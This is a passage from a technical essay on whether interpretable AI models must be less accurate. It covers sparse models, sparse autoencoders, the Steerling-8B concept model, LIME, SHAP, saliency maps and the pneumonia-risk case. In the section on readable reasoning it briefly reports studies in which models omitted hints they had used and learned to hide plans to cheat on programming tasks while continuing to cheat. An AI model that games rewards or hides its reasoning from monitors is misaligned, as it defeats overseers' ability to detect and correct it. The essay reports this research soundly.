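where M is the number of neurons relative to the length of the vector and K is the number that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times wider cancels this out. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that large readable models may therefore not have to predict worse. This is promising, but all 35 models had only five layers, and the attention part of each stayed dense. Width also brought diminishing returns. In the widest model with K = 8, almost 23% of the neurons were practically never active.

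### Sparse autoencoders

Both kinds of sparse model have to be trained from scratch. A sparse autoencoder works on a model that already exists. It takes a vector x from inside the model and rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

x̂ = D × TopK(E × x + b) + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rewritten vector x̂ as close to x as possible. Researchers then try to work out what each feature means, as they do for neurons.

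Using the features only to inspect the original model does not affect its performance. To measure how much the features leave out, researchers replace x with x̂ and let the model continue. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reports this test on GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. With the replaced vectors, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

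The drop in performance can look small on other measures. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10.0 if the vector is deleted and to 2.3 if the autoencoder's rewritten version replaces it. The autoencoder then avoids (10 − 2.3)/(10 − 2), or 96%, of the increase in loss that deletion causes. But in the ordinary models that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, loss fell only in proportion to computing^(−0.060). At that rate, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.0 takes about ten times as much computing.

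The features may also differ from the ones the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because the neurons of their sparse model were already readable. An autoencoder rebuilt one layer's output with a squared error of 3.8%, but the closest match between its features and the true neurons averaged 0.47. On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.71. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that descriptions based on ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features, so the rewriting may not always be necessary.

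### A layer of named concepts

The company Guide Labs has built a concept bottleneck, a design first tried on images, into a language model. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) announced that the design worked at 8 billion parameters "without sacrificing performance". Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), made the more cautious claim that the model performed within range of others trained on two to seven times more data. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

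According to Madsen and colleagues' full report, the concept layer sits just before the final step and splits the model's vector into three parts:

vector = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The final step only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. A program labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with about 33,000 named concepts, and the model learns three times as many unnamed ones by itself. For each token, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute.

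The remainder is not readable. Removing it would have made the last step fully readable by sending every prediction through the concepts, but in a small-scale test this reduced performance so much that the developers kept the remainder. Before instruction tuning, the concepts accounted for 87.6% of the scores by size, but that figure includes unnamed concepts as well as named ones. The network that calculates the concepts is as opaque as any other transformer.

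The developers also trained small models with and without the layer, across a thousandfold range of computing. They concluded that the layer worsens prediction by a small amount that does not grow with model size. This is plausible, since the layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million but only 4% in Steerling-8B. However, the fitted curves are too uncertain to show whether the conclusion is right. Taken literally, they imply that very large models would predict better with the layer than without it. For models that write one token at a time, the minimum loss would be 1.19 with the layer and 1.86 without it. The developers attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models, which had far too many concepts for their size.

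At full size, Steerling-8B was compared with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives the models' average scores on seven tests before instruction tuning and on six tests afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction tuning (%) | After instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
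| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not included |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The report describes Steerling-8B as within about 10% of the other models' average. That is roughly true of its score before instruction tuning, which was 11% below the average. After tuning it was 26% below, and only Llama 2, from 2023, did worse. LLaDA is the closest in design, because both models fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. Before tuning, it scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B.

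The other models had more training, so these gaps do not measure how much the concept layer lowers performance. Madsen and colleagues also found that they had hidden too much of the text late in training and included too little mathematics and code, mistakes unrelated to readability. Correcting these mistakes in a short extra round of training raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 17 points. A fair test would compare the model with another 8-billion-parameter model that had the same training but no concept layer.

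In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Steerling-8B detected 35% of the hazards, compared with 45% for Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. It also raised false alarms on about 30% of the harmless cases, compared with 16% for Qwen. The concept layer may not explain the whole gap, because the Qwen version was trained to follow instructions and a program scored both models' answers by looking for keywords.

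The same study tried to correct Steerling-8B's mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most closely connected with each kind of hazard. On cases written by physicians, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong. In Qwen, the researchers found a direction in the internal vectors that separated noticed hazards from missed ones. Shifting the vectors strongly in that direction corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. In this test, Steerling-8B, the readable model, was less accurate than Qwen and harder to correct.

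Guide Labs' own tests of changing concepts were more favourable. Amplifying a concept made the model write about it, and the output scored 1.15 out of 2 for relevance and fluency combined. But an earlier version of the model scored 1.16 when the researchers named and described the concept in the prompt instead.

### Readable reasoning

Written reasoning is legible if a reader can follow and check it, and faithful if it describes what led to the answer. A model that has memorized an answer from its training data could write a clear derivation that is legible but unfaithful, because the derivation played no part in producing the answer. Madsen and colleagues give this possibility as one reason to prefer a readable calculation.

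In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful by adding hints about the answer to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote reasoning that people could read. When they used a hint, however, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a 2024 OpenAI study, is the best-known measurement of how much performance is lost when language models are made legible. The researchers trained models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the models only for correct answers, the solutions became harder to check, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

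They then added a smaller model, the verifier, which learned to judge whether a solution was correct. The main model earned a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played the "helpful prover" and with wrong ones when it played the "sneaky prover". Over several rounds, people became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with rewards for correct answers alone. The researchers called this difference a legibility tax.

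Later results suggest that weaker readability requirements reduce performance less. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a version of its R1 model trained only for correct results mixed languages and was hard to read. Adding a reward for staying in one language made the text easier to read but lowered performance slightly. Readers may still be unable to check the argument.

Readability sometimes requires extra computing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The longer reasoning makes misbehaviour easier for an observer to detect, but the smaller model uses more computing overall.

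Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can also make it less faithful. In another OpenAI experiment from 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the plan and often kept cheating. The researchers recommended against training directly on the reasoning, even if avoiding it means giving up some improvement in performance or behaviour.

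### Readable designs and leading models

DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, on mathematics and programming. A model can therefore perform at a leading level while producing readable reasoning, at least if "readable" means little more than being in ordinary language, although the network that produces the reasoning is still a black box.

No model with a readable internal calculation has come close to that standard. Gao and colleagues' models complete short pieces of code, and Korznikov and colleagues' models write children's stories. Steerling-8B can do much more, but when it came out in 2026 it was less accurate than models of the same size from 2024. Some of this gap reflects how little anyone has spent on readable language models, which fits Rudin's point that black boxes often perform better because nobody tried hard enough to build an alternative.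 Lack of effort explains less in the case of weight-sparse transformers, because they would need at least 100 times the computing of a dense model and the largest developers already spend as much on training as they can afford.

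## Can a black box be explained afterwards at no cost?

A post-hoc explanation cannot lower a model's accuracy, because it does not change the model. This makes it attractive for images and language, where readable models are still less accurate than the best black boxes. However, the explanation may describe the model wrongly or leave out what people need to know. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces what the model does. One simple measure of it is the share of cases in which a readable model built to imitate the black box gives the same answer.

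### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, explain one prediction at a time by giving every feature a number. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the black box on all of them and fits a simple model g to the results. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of the features, and LIME picks the weights that minimise

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original case. The weights in g are the explanation. Suppose a loan model's estimate of risk falls steeply with income up to $40,000 and then levels off. LIME would give income a large negative weight for an applicant who earns $30,000 and almost none for one who earns $90,000.

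SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in the set S keep this case's values and the others take values drawn from the data. Adding feature j to the set changes that average, but the size of the change depends on which features are already there. SHAP therefore averages the change over every order in which the d features could arrive:

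φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S of features that excludes feature j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j.

The model in the earlier worked example is f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average prediction is 0. When both features are +1, the prediction is 2.5, and fixing only one of them at +1 gives an average prediction of 1.

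| Order | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 1 − 0 = 1 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The two values add up to 2.5, the difference between this prediction and the average one. If x₂ is −1 instead, the prediction is −0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.75 to x₁ and −1.25 to x₂. The credit for x₁ = +1 differs between the two cases because SHAP splits the interaction equally between the features. With 20 features there are more than a million sets to average over, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of them (KernelSHAP) or use shortcuts that work only for decision trees (TreeSHAP).

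### Must an explanation be complete to be useful?

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If a readable explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, nobody would need the black box. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and people who can't tell which cases those are have no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

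Users can sometimes tell that an explanation is wrong by comparing its output with the black box's for a given case, and can discard it when the two differ. This doesn't help when the outputs agree for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can match many of the predictions of one that doesn't.

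Rudin's argument holds against explanations meant to stand in for the model. Many explanations are meant to do much less. "The bank would have approved this application with one fewer missed payment" leaves out almost everything about the bank's model, but it may be exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The SHAP value of 1.25 is also exactly right for the quantity SHAP is defined to measure. Such statements become misleading when people take them to mean something else.

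An explanation can help without being complete. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* on 720 small language models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten fields by following a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Another AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and tried to predict the rest. It did 3 to 5 percentage points better when it also received gradient-based scores, which estimate how strongly each field affects a decision but do not contain the tree's structure or thresholds.

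But the gain was small and appeared only when the model gave no explanation or a false one. When the researchers had trained a model to state its true rule, asking it for the rule worked at least as well as any method of inspecting its internals. Sparse autoencoders and two other methods gave no reliable benefit. A program read the scores, and people might make better or worse use of them.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

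In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer published a more direct test of how much explanations leave out. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it alone. They compared four methods. SHAP and LIME explain single cases. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep the values they have in the data. Accumulated local effects (ALE) also produces one curve per feature, but it adds up small changes in the prediction within narrow ranges of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations such as a two-year-old who weighs 80 kilograms.

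The test went as follows:

1. They trained a black box on three quarters of a data set and computed the explanations from those cases only.
2. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature. PDP and ALE already have this form. For SHAP and LIME, they divided each feature's range into 20 bins and averaged the scores in each bin. LIME's weights are slopes, so they first multiplied each one by the distance between the case's value and the feature's average.
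3. For each new case, they read off every curve at the case's values and added up the readings. They adjusted only the overall level, so the predictor contained almost nothing that was not in the explanation.
4. They compared the results with the black box's predictions and with the true outcomes.

They did this for 13 real data sets and four kinds of black box (random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines), with 20 random splits of the data for each combination. When they shuffled the values along each curve to check that the test depended on the explanations, the rebuilt predictors did worse than always predicting the average.

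The table gives the average R-squared against the black box's own predictions for all 13 data sets, and the AUC against true outcomes. AUC applies only to classification, so that figure covers at most the eight classification sets.

| Predictor | R² against the black box | AUC against true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, trained on the outcomes | | 0.900 |
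| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model, trained on the outcomes | | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The predictor rebuilt from SHAP performs almost as well as the smooth additive spline model. It could hardly do much better, because adding up one curve per feature produces an additive model, wherever the curves come from. In the worked example, x₁ = +1 received a credit of 1.25 in one case and 0.75 in the other, which average to 1. The rebuilt predictor is therefore x₁ + x₂, the same as the best additive model found earlier. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the explanations and the black box to interactions.

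SHAP's lead over PDP depends on the data. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP on all five designs, as the researchers' theory predicts. On the real data, where features are related, SHAP led on 12 of 13 data sets. LIME scores low partly because the program shrinks its weights towards zero. When the researchers rescaled the curves to fit the black box, LIME's R-squared rose from 0.540 to 0.762 and SHAP's only from 0.798 to 0.823.

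Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's advice. A developer who keeps the black box gets its extra accuracy, and the explanations convey nearly as much about the task as the additive model would. They add that this doesn't settle the debate, because a fidelity score can't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

Their figures can also support Rudin's side. The black box's advantage of 0.017 AUC comes largely from interactions, which the explanations leave out, so a bank using it would not see the main reason it is more accurate. The additive model is a little less accurate, but its curves show the whole calculation. Better readable models also include pair terms, which this one lacks, and an EBM with them nearly matched the best black box on Krishnamoorthy's real data sets.

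Averages also can't show how good the explanation is for any one person. Two predictors can have almost the same AUC and still rank particular applicants very differently. SHAP's curves, with an R-squared of 0.798, miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions, and the missing variation could be concentrated in a few unusual cases. The researchers left out one data set on which PDP had failed so badly for one kind of model that the result dominated the averages. They did not test whether people could understand the curves, and they note that an explanation spread over forty features could score well but be useless in practice.

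Fidelity is hard to measure. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures rated the intact version better. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, did so 98% of the time. Two measures that favor explanations concentrated on few features rated the damaged version better about two thirds of the time, because noise tends to inflate the scores of a few features.

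### When explanations disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation but made refusal less likely in another.

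The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four data sets. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. On tabular data, methods tended to disagree at least as much about a neural network as about logistic regression. On photographs, by contrast, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features when both scored the same large regions of the image. Two methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001, so agreement depends heavily on the size of the features.

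In a follow-up survey, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and described how they would choose between them. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

SHAP and LIME can disagree about a prediction and both be correct. Suppose the interaction in the worked example is three times as strong, so that f = x₁ + x₂ + 1.5·x₁·x₂, and take the case x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1. SHAP gives x₁ a credit of +0.25. If the features can also take values in between, raising x₁ slightly changes the prediction at a rate of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so LIME gives x₁ a negative weight. The signs differ because SHAP compares the case with the whole data set, while LIME compares it with close neighbours. The data scientist who recalled the refused loan could have seen this kind of conflict.

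*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between such methods to how differently they treat interactions and related features. It divides the data into regions where both effects are weak, which makes the explanations more consistent. *XALIGN* (2026) uses agreement as a practical sign of robustness, but acknowledges that it does not prove an explanation right. Even TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, two versions of one method, did not always agree on the direction or size of a feature's effect.

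*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training. This may give users more consistent explanations, but the developer is no longer training for accuracy alone, so the model may be less accurate. Agreement is also weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model when the model has been trained to produce it.

### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

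For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a category would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation gives a cleaner picture by discarding negative values as it works back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

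A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks for this. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so it can only memorise the labels. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

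Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised much of the network, the positive and negative values in its map of one test photograph had changed, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so a person judging by eye could easily have accepted the map.

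Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images could explain the failures. If a photograph has one centred object, a saliency method may highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks where the maps for trained and untrained networks should differ, for example by putting an espresso next to a baboon and training the network to name only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained ones.

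Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a meaningless map can get an excellent score, because the check gives higher scores to maps that change more, and pure noise changes the most. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so a faithful map should still leave out anything the lower layers filter out. In a different test, which blurs the supposedly important parts of an image and measures how far the prediction falls, Guided Backpropagation did much better than gradients or Integrated Gradients.

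The checks therefore can't rank methods, and failing one is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. But neither reply disputes that a useful map must depend on the model, or that people can't tell whether it does by looking at it. Passing the checks doesn't make a map informative either. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

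### What a feature's score cannot reveal

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed, for example whether a higher income would get a loan approved. SHAP values are a poor guide to this even in a model with only one feature, where the formula reduces to the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two such models predict a 70% risk for an applicant with three missed payments and a 50% risk on average. The SHAP value is 20 percentage points in both, but a fourth missed payment might raise the risk in one model and lower it in the other.

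Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and an average or baseline prediction.
- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the score it would get from its own curve alone.

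SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any score and any behaviour near the case, a flexible enough class of models contains one with that score and that behaviour, because the model can bend elsewhere to make the total come out right. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the case. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where each term is the chance of a correct answer, in the worst case, when one or the other description is true. A coin toss achieves 50% for both, and no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee a better combination.

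The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough to vary freely away from the case being explained, which includes neural networks but not linear models. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question, and the user must know nothing else about the model. The theorem concerns the worst model in the class, so it does not show that ordinary trained models behave this badly.

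Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, perhaps because models trained on tables are often fairly simple, but no method did well on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel.

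The researchers recommend asking a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For one feature, the chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to it after n random trials is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range of feature values to test, and L limits how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a 92% chance. Checking ten features jointly takes about 20,000 trials, because the number of combinations grows so fast. This also leaves the black box's accuracy untouched, but it requires access to the model and a known limit on L.

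*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest, and proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features together using a network designed for the purpose, which means changing the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative results to more methods. It defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some way the model could behave on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any other case in a tiny leaf and change its prediction there without changing the SHAP values. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

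This is compatible with Selbæk and Hammer's success in rebuilding predictions from SHAP, because they measured how well the explanations worked on average for models trained on real data. Günther and colleagues ask what a user can conclude with certainty about any model in the class. Explanations that work well on average may be enough for exploring data or finding bugs, and Günther and colleagues accept both uses. But a loan applicant who changes jobs because of an explanation needs it to be right about their own case.

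Some explanations are informative even for very complex models. If a bank can prove that a certain change is the smallest one that would reverse its decision, the applicant knows that no smaller change will do. In practice, programs search for a small change without proving that it is the smallest. SHAP also becomes informative if the user knows that the model is a decision tree of limited depth, and gradients become informative if the user knows that the model's output and slope cannot change too quickly. Developers can guarantee these limits by restricting the model before they train it. This may reduce its accuracy, but the restriction can be much looser than one that makes the whole model readable.

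## Can readability improve performance?

The comparisons so far mostly scored models on fixed data, with nobody acting on the predictions. In practice, developers can correct the data and change the training, and a person often makes the final decision. Readability could improve the result at each of these stages. Developers have found serious faults in their data by reading a model, but in controlled experiments explanations have done little to help the people who use a model.

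### Finding faults in the data

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers nevertheless decided against using the neural network on patients.

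The reason was a rule in a less accurate model made of readable if-then rules, which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below that of other patients. But a hospital that sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the care that had made the risk low.

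The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma column. But they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also get especially intensive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. With logistic regression, the researchers could read every weight and change the one for asthma.

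Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to build a GA2M, an additive model that includes terms for pairs of variables, and held out 4,352 of those patients for testing. They also used a much larger data set to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths, AUC | Readmission, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
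| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M was the most accurate of these models on pneumonia and practically tied with boosting on readmission. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see it in the asthma graph. A developer can delete that term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Other graphs revealed more oddities. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients had received earlier or more intensive care. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal.

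Repairing the asthma term would not improve the AUC. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that ignores the link between asthma and survival will probably score slightly worse. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Insurers want to predict deaths under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. The repair makes the model more useful for the doctor's decision, but nobody can calculate by how much from these data because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

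A post-hoc method might also have revealed the asthma pattern in the neural network. But the additive model's 56 terms are its whole calculation, so a doctor who has checked them all knows there are no others.

Rudin reports a gain in ordinary accuracy from her work on New York City's power grid, where the records were messy and hard to combine. On fixed data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved significantly when the team interpreted the results and reprocessed the data, because they could correct errors and discover false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had constructed along the way. Rudin writes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "reversed" in such cases.

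Better data can also help a black box. A company could use a readable model to find the errors and then train boosted trees on the corrected data, and the performance gap might not shrink at all. In New York, the sparse models were still the most accurate after the corrections, but complex models rarely have much of an advantage on noisy problems like this one. It was also a single project, with no second team using only black boxes for comparison.

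### Explanations as a training signal

Developers can also use explanations during training. In their 2021 retrospective on DARPA's programme, Gunning and colleagues report evidence that "explainability can improve performance", although the programme had started on the assumption that the two are in tension. They suggest that a system learns better representations of the world when it must also produce explanations, which act as additional supervision. They add that this may not be true in all cases, and that researchers still have to work out when it is.

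A simple version of the idea is to penalise a model for errors in its explanation as well as in its prediction, as in the joint concept bottleneck. This gives the model more to learn from each case, since a photograph labelled with wing colour and beak shape as well as "sparrow" provides several facts instead of one. In the 2020 concept bottleneck study, such labels made an ordinary network better at identifying birds but no easier to follow, since its final step could ignore the concepts. Networks that had to base every prediction on the concepts were less accurate than one trained only on species labels.

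Labels of this kind take a lot of human work. *IMPACTX* (2025) contrasts methods in which people direct a model's attention with newer ones that automatically feed post-hoc explanations back into training. Its method takes the explanations from a teacher model, and the resulting models predict better than the same kind of model trained without them. These explanations add no new facts about the cases, so the gain has to come from steering the model towards more useful features.

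Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues that the trade-off arises only because researchers treat explanation and prediction as separate goals. Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses three language-model agents. The first describes in ordinary language how the features in a table relate to the outcome, the second uses that description to make predictions, and the third examines the errors and revises the instructions for the next round, until the error stabilizes. To produce varied explanations, the system starts from several differently worded prompts and hides a random 20% of the features in each round. RashomonLLM was significantly more accurate than leading prediction models and explainable methods at predicting customer departures, patient survival, and viewer clicks on Kuaishou, a live-streaming platform.

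Li also proves that a good explanation limits how much worse a model can do than the best one available:

extra loss ≤ 2B × √(D/2)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one case, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pattern implied by the explanation is from the true one. With B = 1, a D of 0.02 allows an extra loss of up to 0.2, and a D of 0.0002 allows up to 0.02. The proof assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the explanation.

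To illustrate this, Li generated 10,000 artificial credit scores with the formula

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

and had a system based on GPT-4o predict them with explanations of varying quality.

| Explanation given to the model | RMSE |
|---|---|
| None | 5.97 |
| True explanation with 10% noise | 3.36 |
| True explanation with 5% noise | 1.84 |
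| True explanation with 1% noise | 0.98 |
| True explanation | 0.81 |

The error fell by 86%, but it was small to begin with. These scores have a standard deviation of about 69 points, so the model already had an R-squared above 0.99 without any explanation. The true explanation here also describes the rule that produced the scores, so it practically gave the model the answer. Ordinary linear regression, which is readable, would have recovered the formula from the data.

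RashomonLLM's results on real data are better evidence, but they concern a different kind of explanation. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationship in the data, even if it doesn't match how the model computes its output. The agent that makes the predictions is still a language model, and the written reasoning of such models often omits factors that influenced their answers. Li's results suggest that good descriptions of the data improve predictions, but they are not evidence that a model people can follow predicts better.

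### Do people decide better with a readable model?

Many models only advise a person, so they should be judged by whether that person's final decision is right. Rudin argues that people can more easily combine a readable model's output with their own knowledge. COMPAS, for example, does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. If the model were open, a judge could see the omission and allow for it.

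Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing inside a model helps people. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw how it worked or saw it as a black box. The researchers made every version predict the same price for a given apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

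In the first experiment, each person saw twelve apartments in New York. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see inside the two-feature model were better at guessing its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped. The last two apartments were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model's predictions for them were badly wrong. People who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw a black box.

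The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overwhelmed people. In the last experiment, the disadvantage disappeared among participants who saw a message pointing out that an apartment was unusual. It was also absent from the third experiment, in which people made their own estimate before seeing the model. These findings are compatible with the pneumonia case, where specialists could examine the whole model before anyone used it. The participants here were laypeople who had to judge predictions one at a time.

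### Explanations and human-AI teams

Many more experiments have tested explanations of single predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one such study, on detecting deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with an explained AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is so much more accurate, any explanation that makes people trust it more will raise their accuracy, but using the AI alone would be more accurate still.

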